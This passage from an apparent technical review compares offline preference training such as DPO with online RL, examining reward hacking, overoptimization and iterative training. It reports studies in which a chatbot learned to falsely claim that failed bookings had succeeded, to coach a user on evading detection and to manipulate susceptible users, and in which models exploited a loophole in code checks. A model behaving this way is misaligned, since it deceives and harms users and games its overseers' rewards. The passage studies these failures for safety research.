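Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is one point better, so DPO fits that difference by setting $\theta = 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become 67%, 9% and 24%. The probability of the second response, which is the best, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If most of the comparisons had been between the first two responses, DPO would have moved $\theta$ the other way and improved the model. RL with the true rewards would improve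 the model regardless of which pairs were common.

One adjustable number is an extreme restriction, but a language model also has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. The theorem that DPO and online RL share an optimum doesn't apply when the model can't represent that optimum.

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each stored response. These numbers account for preferences that the model can't represent, and a penalty discourages values that would change the solution RL would reach. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model's accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO reduced accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. These tests measure knowledge and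 reasoning, so they don't show whether AuxDPO also prevents failures like the loss of refusals.

### A stronger penalty on rare responses

Other repairs try to limit how far a model can move on weak evidence. Their theoretical guarantees treat the reward function behind the labels as true quality. If raters consistently prefer long answers, that preference counts as part of true quality. These methods can therefore protect against gaps and chance errors in the data, but not against a consistent bias.

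Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of DPO. With $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The added $z$ comes from penalizing chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare response becomes common. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million exploit, the KL-penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ produced the exploit almost every time. Under χPO's penalty, the exploit becomes only about 18 times as likely, or about 18 in a million. This is similar to the effect of a quantilizer's cap.

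χPO's guarantee compares the trained model with any other model $\pi^*$. Its shortfall in true quality is at most about

$$K\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}}, \qquad C^* = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $K$ depends on the range of rewards and the set of models under consideration. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time, $C^*$ is 10. The data therefore has to cover one good model well, whereas DPO needs coverage of every model that training might produce.

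χPO doesn't remove the tie in the three-response case, since its loss also depends only on compared responses. It limits the damage instead. The guarantee assumes a cap on the difference between the implicit rewards of any two responses, including unseen ones. With a cap of one point and $\beta = 0.1$, no response can become more than about nine times as likely as under the reference model. The same cap would let DPO make a response up to 22,000 times as likely.

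The guarantee also requires that the pairs come from the reference model and that preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no offline method can have a general guarantee based on coverage of one good model.

They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o as the judge:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
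|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The two methods do about equally well at the ordinary setting in the first row. χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long, the same conditions in which it held up better than DPO in the newer test by Pipano and colleagues.

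χPO did less well in experiments by Rashidinejad and Tian, who scored models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an AI judge and a correction for length. When the preference pairs came from other models, χPO won 11.1% and 13.2% of comparisons in two setups, while DPO won 18.5% and 22.5%. When the pairs came from the model's own samples, χPO was level with DPO or slightly ahead. This fits the theory, which covers only data from the reference model, a serious restriction for developers who rely on public datasets.

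### Pessimism about what the data leaves open

Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, is meant for data from any source. It starts from a pessimistic rule that scores each model under the least favourable reward function that fits the data reasonably well, then chooses the model with the highest score. The resulting loss resembles DPO without a reference model. It divides log-probabilities by response length and adds a supervised term for preferred responses.

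In the three-response case, the supervised term breaks the tie. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ won once, and any probability on $y_3$ leaves less for them, so the best solution is (0.5, 0.5, 0). POWER is guaranteed to compete with the best model that the dataset covers. Huang and colleagues prove that adding only a supervised term to ordinary DPO doesn't provide this kind of guarantee for general classes of models.

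POWER handles the constructed case in which a poor response wins by chance, but it still fails when a good response loses by chance. To address this, Rashidinejad and Tian add labels that change during training. Each label gradually moves towards a value at which the pair no longer changes the model. The model learns from a frequent comparison before its label has moved far, but a rare comparison has little effect, so the model treats that pair mostly as it did before training.

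With both parts, the method won 31.5% and 27.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons in the two setups where χPO did badly. It also beat DPO by about five to six points when the pairs came from the model's own samples. But part of the gain may come from correcting for length, since SimPO, which also divides by length but has no supervised term, scored 25.4% and 24.4% in the first two setups. The benchmark measures general chat quality, not how often either kind of chance error occurred.

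Reward model distillation, the repair proposed by Fisch and colleagues, brings back a separate reward model but keeps training offline. Developers fit a reward model $r$ to the preferences and then train the language model to match its score differences by minimizing

$$\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right)^2$$

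This gives training a finite target. If the reward model scores one response two points above another and $\beta$ is 0.1, the difference in log-ratios should reach 20 and then stop growing. Ordinary DPO would keep increasing it if the higher-scoring response had won its only comparison. The pessimistic version allows for several plausible reward models and adds a penalty when the language model assigns too little probability to responses that the reference model often produces.

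Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on pairs of Reddit summaries labelled by an "oracle" reward model. They selected 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, and scored the finished models with the same oracle. Distillation did about as well as earlier offline methods when the selection introduced no bias, but beat DPO and IPO when it did, especially in its pessimistic form.

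Distillation reaches the same optimum as online RL only if its training pairs cover every possible response. The pairs don't need human labels, so developers can add as many as they like and let the reward model score them. In the three-response case, they could break the tie by adding pairs that contain $y_3$. But the result would then depend on the reward model's score for a response that nobody had compared. If that score was too high, the language model would learn the error without any online training.

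## What happens to the protection when the data is refreshed

Developers often run DPO in rounds, sampling and judging new responses before each one, or train offline first and online afterwards. Each round is offline, but between rounds the evaluator judges responses from the newly trained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, therefore concludes that iterative DPO is "best understood as an on-policy method", meaning one that learns from the current model's own responses.

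### How rounds rebuild the search

New rounds restore the feedback loop that a fixed dataset rules out. If the evaluator overrates flattery, the first round of DPO makes flattering responses more common. The updated model's new pairs then contain more flattery, some of it stronger than anything in the first set, and the evaluator's verdicts on those pairs reward it again in the next round. How far the process can go depends partly on the reference model. Developers often use the model from one round as the reference model for the next. With ideal data and training, each round then multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so after $t$ rounds

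$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the same model that a single round would produce with $\beta$ divided by $t$. With the raters who pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and $\beta = 1$, one round leads to 60% long answers, five rounds to 88% and ten rounds to 98%, the same as a single round at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty is equally strong in every round, but it measures distance from a starting point that changes each round.

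If every round instead restarts from the original model and keeps it as the reference, the target stays at 60% regardless of the number of rounds. New responses can still expose new evaluator errors, but the penalty covers the model's whole distance from the original.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran rounds of DPO on preference data that always ranked the latest model's responses above the original model's. When each round continued from the last, the trait often grew stronger, in some runs until it was extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly didn't grow. One combination of settings did amplify it, but only through the second round. The restarted models also received less training in total,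 which may account for part of the difference.

No evaluator judged quality in this experiment, so a loop can strengthen a trait just because the newest responses keep being preferred. An AI judge also scored the continually trained models as fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related problem with moving the reference, where any distortion of the model by noisy preferences in one round becomes part of the next round's objective.

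### What decides the speed

The number of rounds limits how often the model can build on an earlier mistake by the evaluator. Three rounds of DPO allow this twice, while the online runs by Tang and colleagues allowed it thousands of times, because they made 4,000 updates, each on new responses. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that offline training repeated for fewer than ten rounds is much less likely to lead to reward hacking than fully online training. But a few rounds can be enough for the model to build on a common error. In the format-bias study by Zhang and colleagues, the second and third rounds of DPO added most of the bold text.

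The number of samples per prompt also matters. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces $K$ samples, a person picks one with probability proportional to $e^r$, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds give the same model as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$, even though the training never uses a reward or a rejected response.

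With $K$ samples per prompt, no response can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round, so a small $K$ limits how quickly an exploit can spread. An exploit that starts as one in a million responses would need at least ten rounds to make up most of them with four samples per prompt, and at least five rounds with 16. A quantilizer similarly limits how much more likely a response can become, but DPO does not.

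Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of $e^r$ rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The guaranteed gain is therefore largest when some responses score much better than others, and it shrinks as the model comes to produce mostly the highest-scoring responses. Mixing a fixed share of the original data into every round keeps the model's KL divergence from that data bounded.

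Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how much selection alone can change a model's answers. They trained a Qwen model to give two kinds of answers: good ones that mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and poor ones that didn't. They then trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's rankings of the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. With one sample per prompt, 45% of answers mentioned "AI". This rose to 82% when the reward model picked the best of four samples, and to 97% when it picked the best of 16.

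Sampling more answers per problem also speeds up exploitation during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 online RL runs on programming problems whose automatic checks had a loophole. Models reached the point of exploiting the loophole in at least half of their answers sooner when more answers were sampled per problem, and also when the problems were ordered from easy to hard.

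Rounds can also happen unplanned. Ferbach and colleagues point to the image generator Midjourney, which offers users four pictures per request. The pictures that users chose to enlarge went into a public dataset that others can train on. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when users' choices determine what the next model learns from, those choices act as a reward function that nobody wrote down and that may work against safety training.

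### Manipulation learned from users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a chatbot learns in rounds from its own users. They used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from responses marked as good or bad, such as with a thumbs up or down, so it doesn't need pairs. In most runs, a round went as follows:

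1. The current model held one conversation from each of 160 starting situations per environment.
2. Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The program kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.
4. The chatbot trained on these examples once, and the updated version held the next round's conversations.

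In the four kinds of conversation, users asked for support with problems such as addiction, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, or views on politics. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. At first its behavior was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its advice on harmful actions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In the support conversations, it learned to encourage whatever the user wanted to do. When one pharmacist was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for gambling, the chatbot called the plan clever and advised the pharmacist on how to avoid detection.

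The chatbot also learned whom to manipulate. In another version of the support conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage those users while behaving properly with the rest. It learned to do this even when the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. When the starting situations were identical, it worked out who was susceptible during the conversation, but less accurately, behaving harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

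The KTO loss doesn't seem to be the main cause. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues used plain supervised training on the best-rated conversations and got similar results, although more slowly and less reliably. This limits the argument that imitation is safer than maximizing a score, because that argument assumes the imitated text comes from a trusted source. Here the model repeatedly imitated whichever of its own conversations users had rated highest.

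Filtering the data between rounds helped only in some cases. Before the chatbot trained on the conversations, GPT-4o-mini removed those it classified as harmful. In the booking conversations, the chatbot then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. A filter is another evaluator, and running it every round gave the chatbot repeated chances to find the filter's errors too. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the training data.

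Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity would have given little warning, because the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved some scores but did not make the support conversations much less harmful.

All the users were simulated, and some situations were artificial. For example, users who took harmful advice always had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. No run kept training on the first round's conversations, so the experiments can't show exactly how much of the harm came from refreshing the data. But the original model rarely lied about bookings or encouraged addictions, so a fixed set of its conversations would have contained few such replies to reward. Harmful behaviour also increased substantially in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

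### Retraining the evaluator

A new round of data also lets developers correct the evaluator. If the model has found responses that a reward model overrates, raters can compare them with others, and a reward model trained on the new comparisons should stop overrating those responses.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with online RL over four rounds. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward model usually had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. In each round, the gold model labelled new pairs of the latest language model's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used PPO to optimize the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

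The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setup.

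Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When the team continued from the previous round's model, the model overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the previous model's weights before and after its last round of training did better on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover. A better evaluator therefore doesn't always fix a model that has already exploited a worse one.

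Hahm and colleagues tested retraining with a model whose good answers tended to mention "AI". The model did this mainly when a prompt contained "can you", and 19% of its answers overall mentioned "AI". Both DPO and PPO raised this to 100%. Over five rounds, the team added comparisons of new answers, trained a new reward model and restarted PPO from the original model. The keyword still spread rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, many new pairs had the keyword in both answers, so they gave the reward model less information about it. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the keyword was correlated with good answers in this model.

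Retraining worked in these cases because the source of the new labels didn't share the reward model's mistake. Wolf and colleagues treated their gold model as the truth, and GPT-4.1 preferred answers without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. Retraining can't correct what the raters themselves get wrong. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users preferred to hear that their booking had gone through, so a reward model retrained on their ratings would have learned that preference more accurately.

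Some developers use fewer raters by letting a language model judge its own responses. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses DPO's implicit reward to judge responses for the next round. Win rates fell in the third round, both for this method and for one in which the model judged responses by following written instructions. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts contributed, so the fall isn't clear evidence of exploitation.

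### Does cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a strong KL penalty in the offline stage is counterproductive as a precaution when online training follows. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models. They measured true quality by accuracy on the GSM8K math problems.

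Their damage score starts from the difference between the reward models' score and the true score, after dividing each by the size of its starting value. It then adds up this gap over the run, counting only the moments when the gap is positive:

| $\beta$ in the offline stage | Damage score |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

The paper calls this relationship statistically significant ($p < 0.05$). But three values fall into perfect increasing order by chance one time in six, so a test of their order can't reach that level. The paper also doesn't indicate how much the scores would vary if the runs were repeated.

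The damage score is hard to interpret because the gap was negative for most of the training. A negative gap means that the reward models' normalized score was below the true one, which isn't what reward hacking looks like. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell to about minus three million, possibly because the formula divides by a starting value near zero. The formula adds a constant of about 0.0000001 to that value, so if measured accuracy began at zero and later reached 36%, the gap would be about minus three million. This is conjecture, but it would mean that the supposedly safest run had got better at math. The gaps in the other two runs stayed near zero, where small fluctuations can raise the damage score because it ignores negative values.

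The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\beta$ makes the model's responses less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and makes the reward models easier to exploit. Yet the three versions had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, at 0.81 to 0.82 after DPO, and the high-$\beta$ version's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. In the appendix, they derive that entropy rises with $\beta$, the opposite of the claim the derivation is supposed to prove. The three reward models did disagree more about responses from the versions with higher $\beta$, which fits the explanation.

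The online stage also differed across the three versions. Its penalty was proportional to the $\beta$ from the offline stage, so the highest setting had a penalty nearly eight times as strong as the lowest, before an adjustment for how far the model had moved. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of cautious offline training from that of a different online penalty. No run skipped DPO, so it also can't show whether an offline stage made later hacking better or worse. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need more values of $\beta$ and other models, and the results so far are too weak to count against a cautious first stage.

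### What an offline first stage can promise

An offline stage can make an exploit rarer before online training starts, but how much this helps depends on how the online stage would find the exploit. In the earlier example, where each discovery doubles an exploit's probability, a one-in-a-million exploit took over after about two million samples. If the offline stage made it 100 times rarer, that would take about 200 million samples, which might be longer than the whole run. But once an exploit appears regularly in the samples, its frequency multiplies each round. If it grows fourfold per round, the limit in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyse, making it 100 times rarer adds only three or four rounds. The delay may be even shorter for a graded error such as flattery, because the model can reach the extreme form through milder ones.

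A low rate of bad behaviour after the first stage is therefore weak evidence about later stages. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model, which began manipulating users within a few rounds. In the programming runs by Deng and colleagues, some models that exploited the loophole more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point than models that rarely had. The same starting model also reached it at quite different times depending on the learning rate and the order of the problems. Good scores don't carry over reliably either. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for one small Qwen model, the supervised method with the best scores before RL led to the worst model after RL.

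An offline stage can also create faults that persist through later online training. In OLMo 3, DPO introduced sycophancy that was still present after online RL.

An offline stage gives developers a model they can test before any search begins and return to later. The results from Wolf and colleagues and from Roe and colleagues suggest that restarting each round from such a model, instead of building on the latest one, helps if the model isn't already overoptimized. Keeping it as the reference in every round would also stop the KL penalty from resetting. Neither measure removes errors that the evaluator keeps making.

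## What offline training gives up on hard tasks

Training only offline usually produces a less capable model than training online would. The gap is often small in ordinary conversation, but it can be large in competitive programming, where the starting model rarely writes a program that works.

### DPO and PPO in 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) wanted to know why DPO did so well on academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. They found that PPO did modestly better in dialogue. When they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with the rest tied.

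For programming they used APPS, a set of problems at three levels of difficulty that come with test cases. PPO gave a reward of 10 to a program that passed every test and nothing to any other. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem and the tests sorted them into right and wrong. The table shows how many problems Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts:

| Problem level | Supervised fine-tuning only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
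|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Interview | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| Competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

PPO raised the solve rate by about 15% on introductory problems and more than doubled it on competition problems, although the gain in percentage points was similar at every level. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama did not improve with PPO, so a model may have to be fairly capable before online training helps.

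The gap was widest on CodeContests, a harder set. The model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, tried them on the public tests and submitted ten. It solved 15.2% of the test problems before this training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after offline DPO. The offline pairs included correct programs from the dataset, so a shortage of successes can't explain the zero. The DPO model had started writing meaningless code, which looks like the drift towards responses nobody compared. Iterative DPO also left the model below its starting point, so old responses were probably not the only problem.

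PPO needed careful tuning too. With small batches and default settings, it cut the solve rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. After Xu and colleagues rescaled the reward signal and used much larger batches, PPO solved 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the trained model raised this to 44.4%.

The same study also compared safety on a dataset that labels answers as safe or unsafe. The DPO model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. DPO did much better when the model first had supervised training on the dataset's safe answers and the preference data excluded pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but its answers were less helpful than PPO's. The models that scored safety came from the dataset's developers, so they may share some errors with a reward model trained on the same data.

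Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, on five preference datasets. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs. PPO came out ahead by only 0.7 points on average, but the difference varied by skill:

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 points |
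| Safety | +2.3 points |
| Reasoning | +1.3 points |
| Instruction following | +0.1 points |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 points |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 points |

PPO's safety lead over DPO comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena; on the other four, the two methods scored within a point of each other. Training on the Chatbot Arena pairs lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, DPO, the offline method, learned more of that preference than PPO did, contrary to the argument that offline training is safer. But this is only one dataset, and the smallest of the five.

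Online training can also use problems that nobody has labelled. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the training problems from GSM8K, PPO raised the trained model's accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. DPO would have needed pairs of answers to those problems.

### Scores with newer and older responses

Both studies changed the loss and the source of the responses together, but Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs varied only how often the model wrote new responses. Their mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers. For everyday requests, a reward model was the evaluator in training, and the scores come from two chat benchmarks with AI judges.

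| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

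Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement, both on Math500 (6.3 points out of 11.3) and on AlpacaEval (25.9 out of 55.8). On math, renewing the responses every 100 updates closed the whole gap, but training at that interval was too unstable to use on everyday requests.

We can't conclude from these numbers that the gap is larger on checkable tasks than on uncheckable ones, because accuracy and win rates are different scales. The mathematics result is easier to trust because the test compares answers with a key. On everyday requests, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training as the model learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers. The team compensated by choosing the version of each model with the best length-corrected reward, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length. The AI judges could still share other biases with the reward model.

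Online training on everyday requests also lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. When Lanchantin and colleagues mixed checked math problems into the same run, the score rose to 57.3 instead, and the chat scores were slightly higher than with everyday requests alone. They tried these combinations only with online DPO, so it isn't clear whether offline training on the same requests would have hurt the model's math as much.

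### Why sampling helps when success is rare

A model can learn from its own attempts at a checkable problem only if some are right and some are wrong. If all of them fail, DPO has no preferred response to pair with a rejected one. The model learns nothing with GRPO either, because every attempt's score equals the group's average. In the math runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, the program skipped roughly half the problems in each batch because the attempts were all right or all wrong.

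Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 hard problems once in 100 attempts, and the developers collect eight attempts at each. The chance that a problem has at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

so about 77 problems provide usable pairs. In offline training, the other 923 never contribute anything. In online training, the model returns to them later. If practice on other problems has raised its success rate to 10% by then, eight attempts include a success 57% of the time, and about 570 of the 1,000 problems become usable.

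This effect is stronger on longer tasks. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in nine attempts. A dataset sampled from the starting model would contain hardly any successes, while a model that improves as it trains would soon produce many.

Online training reinforces a one-in-a-million exploit by the same process that reinforces a rare success, so developers can't search for rare successes without also searching for rare exploits. They can only make the evaluator better at telling the two apart.

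Online training is also limited, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. For most of its RL stages, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, removes problems that the model never solves. A model can learn such problems from solutions written by people or stronger models, but this also works offline. How much a model loses by training offline therefore depends on whether a person or another model can already do the task.

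### Same optimizer, same preferences

An automatic checker provides new information every time it runs because it tests the new answer itself, but a reward model fitted to a fixed set of preference pairs does not. It is therefore less obvious why online training should also help with a reward model. Tang and colleagues had found that it did when online and offline training both used the IPO loss. Swamy and colleagues later investigated why in experiments with Pythia models and summaries of Reddit posts.

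Every run used DPO with the same settings, starting model and human preferences. For the online runs, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the human preference pairs ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. The model wrote these summaries once, before the updates, so "online" here means a single semi-online round.

Online DPO's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was still about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and this lead stayed roughly constant when the team trained on smaller fractions of the data. An online round also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels. To check that the models weren't just exploiting GPT-4o, the team calculated how well they did on the training objective itself, and online training did better on that too.

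The team considered five explanations for the online lead and found evidence against each as a complete account:

1. *Fresh responses are valuable in themselves.* But a reward model fitted to the same pairs adds no information about people's preferences when it judges them.
2. *Offline DPO strays too far from the reference model.* Adding a KL penalty measured on fresh responses helps, but doesn't close the whole gap. The online and offline runs also used the same form of penalty.
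3. *Online training is an easier optimization problem.* If redundant samples made the solution easier to find, more of them should help. The team added prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large, and the win rate barely changed.
4. *Reward models make better use of varied data.* The team built a narrower dataset from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. An online round after offline DPO still improved the model.
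5. *Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses.* They did, but they were also more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs from the same dataset. This leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and training data should differ at all.

In the fourth test, an online round that began from the original model did only about as well as offline DPO on the narrower dataset. That round amounted to relabelling the same kind of summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o. The improvement came when an already updated model wrote the new responses, so a separate reward model was not enough.

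### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, which rests on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good response and recognizing one. In their maze example, you can check a route by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find your way from anywhere in the maze you have to know the right turn at every junction.

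A reward model scores a finished summary, while a language model has to choose each word based on how good the finished summary could still be. DPO's implicit reward is built from the language model's own word probabilities, so DPO has to learn this harder task directly. According to the hypothesis, a network needs fewer examples to learn to score. Online training then searches only among language models that would do best under some fairly simple reward model, while offline DPO has to search among all language models.

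If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should disappear when recognizing a good response is no easier than writing one. The team tested this in two ways. With summaries only two words long, online training added about one point to the win rate. In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in a human-written one. Computing this score requires the human summary, and anyone who had it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement here, although an extra pass of offline DPO helped slightly. The team also found that reward models much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging these summaries is relatively simple.

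These experiments are good evidence that online training can do better with the same optimizer and preferences, but much weaker evidence about why. They cover one task and one family of small models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to falsify their hypothesis. The results of the two tests also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so offline DPO has less room to drift towards responses outside the data. A reward model trained on ROUGE-L scores may have been inaccurate on new prompts, since it had no access to the human summaries.

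If the hypothesis is right, the gap should be larger for agents that have to plan over many steps, a prediction that Swamy and colleagues leave for others to test. Offline training would also give up the most performance on tasks where good work is much easier to recognize than to produce. A reliable evaluator is easier to build for such tasks, so online training may also be less risky there than on tasks that raters cannot check.

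### What recent training recipes do

Published recipes from late 2025 and 2026 all rely on online RL for hard tasks, and some run DPO first. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual sequence for reasoning models as supervised fine-tuning, an optional DPO stage, and then RL with rewards from automatic checks.

*Olmo 3* keeps all three stages, although its developers note that most recent reasoning models had skipped preference training. They kept DPO because it improved the model's abilities after supervised training had stopped helping. More supervised training on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B made the model worse, but it improved when they paired the same kind of text with worse answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B and trained with DPO. RL also worked better when it started from the DPO model than from the supervised one. The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues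 measured came from a different DPO stage, which mixed pairs from the same two Qwen models with pairs that a GPT model had judged.

*Olmo 3* uses no KL penalty in its RL stage. It describes this as common practice because it lets the model change more freely, and reports that it did not cause overoptimization. But the rewards for open-ended chat come from an AI judge, which is probably easier to exploit than a check of a math answer. The theoretical comparisons that rely on a KL penalty to keep online RL close to the reference model don't apply to this kind of training.

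*Limite 1B* (2026) also reports using DPO on a small model. The developers first train the model to imitate a stronger one, then run a short DPO stage, and then alternate RL with brief supervised stages. They say they chose the later stages partly because the base model had never learned from its own responses.

Other developers don't use DPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, says that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training because it works well for shaping a model's taste but poorly for making its answers correct. However, the guide assumes that readers start from a model that already follows instructions, and that model's developers may have used DPO.

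The Rufus-Air recipe follows supervised fine-tuning with seven more stages, which Chang and colleagues order mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward. RL on reasoning and coding comes first, using automatic checks for mathematics and code, and RL against an AI judge of open-ended answers comes last, so the model spends less time training against the reward it could most easily exploit. This also limits exploitation, but by shortening the riskiest search rather than avoiding search altogether. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full controlled tests. They also note that the order doesn't protect what the model learned earlier, since each stage changes the same weights.

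### Does powerful AI need RL?

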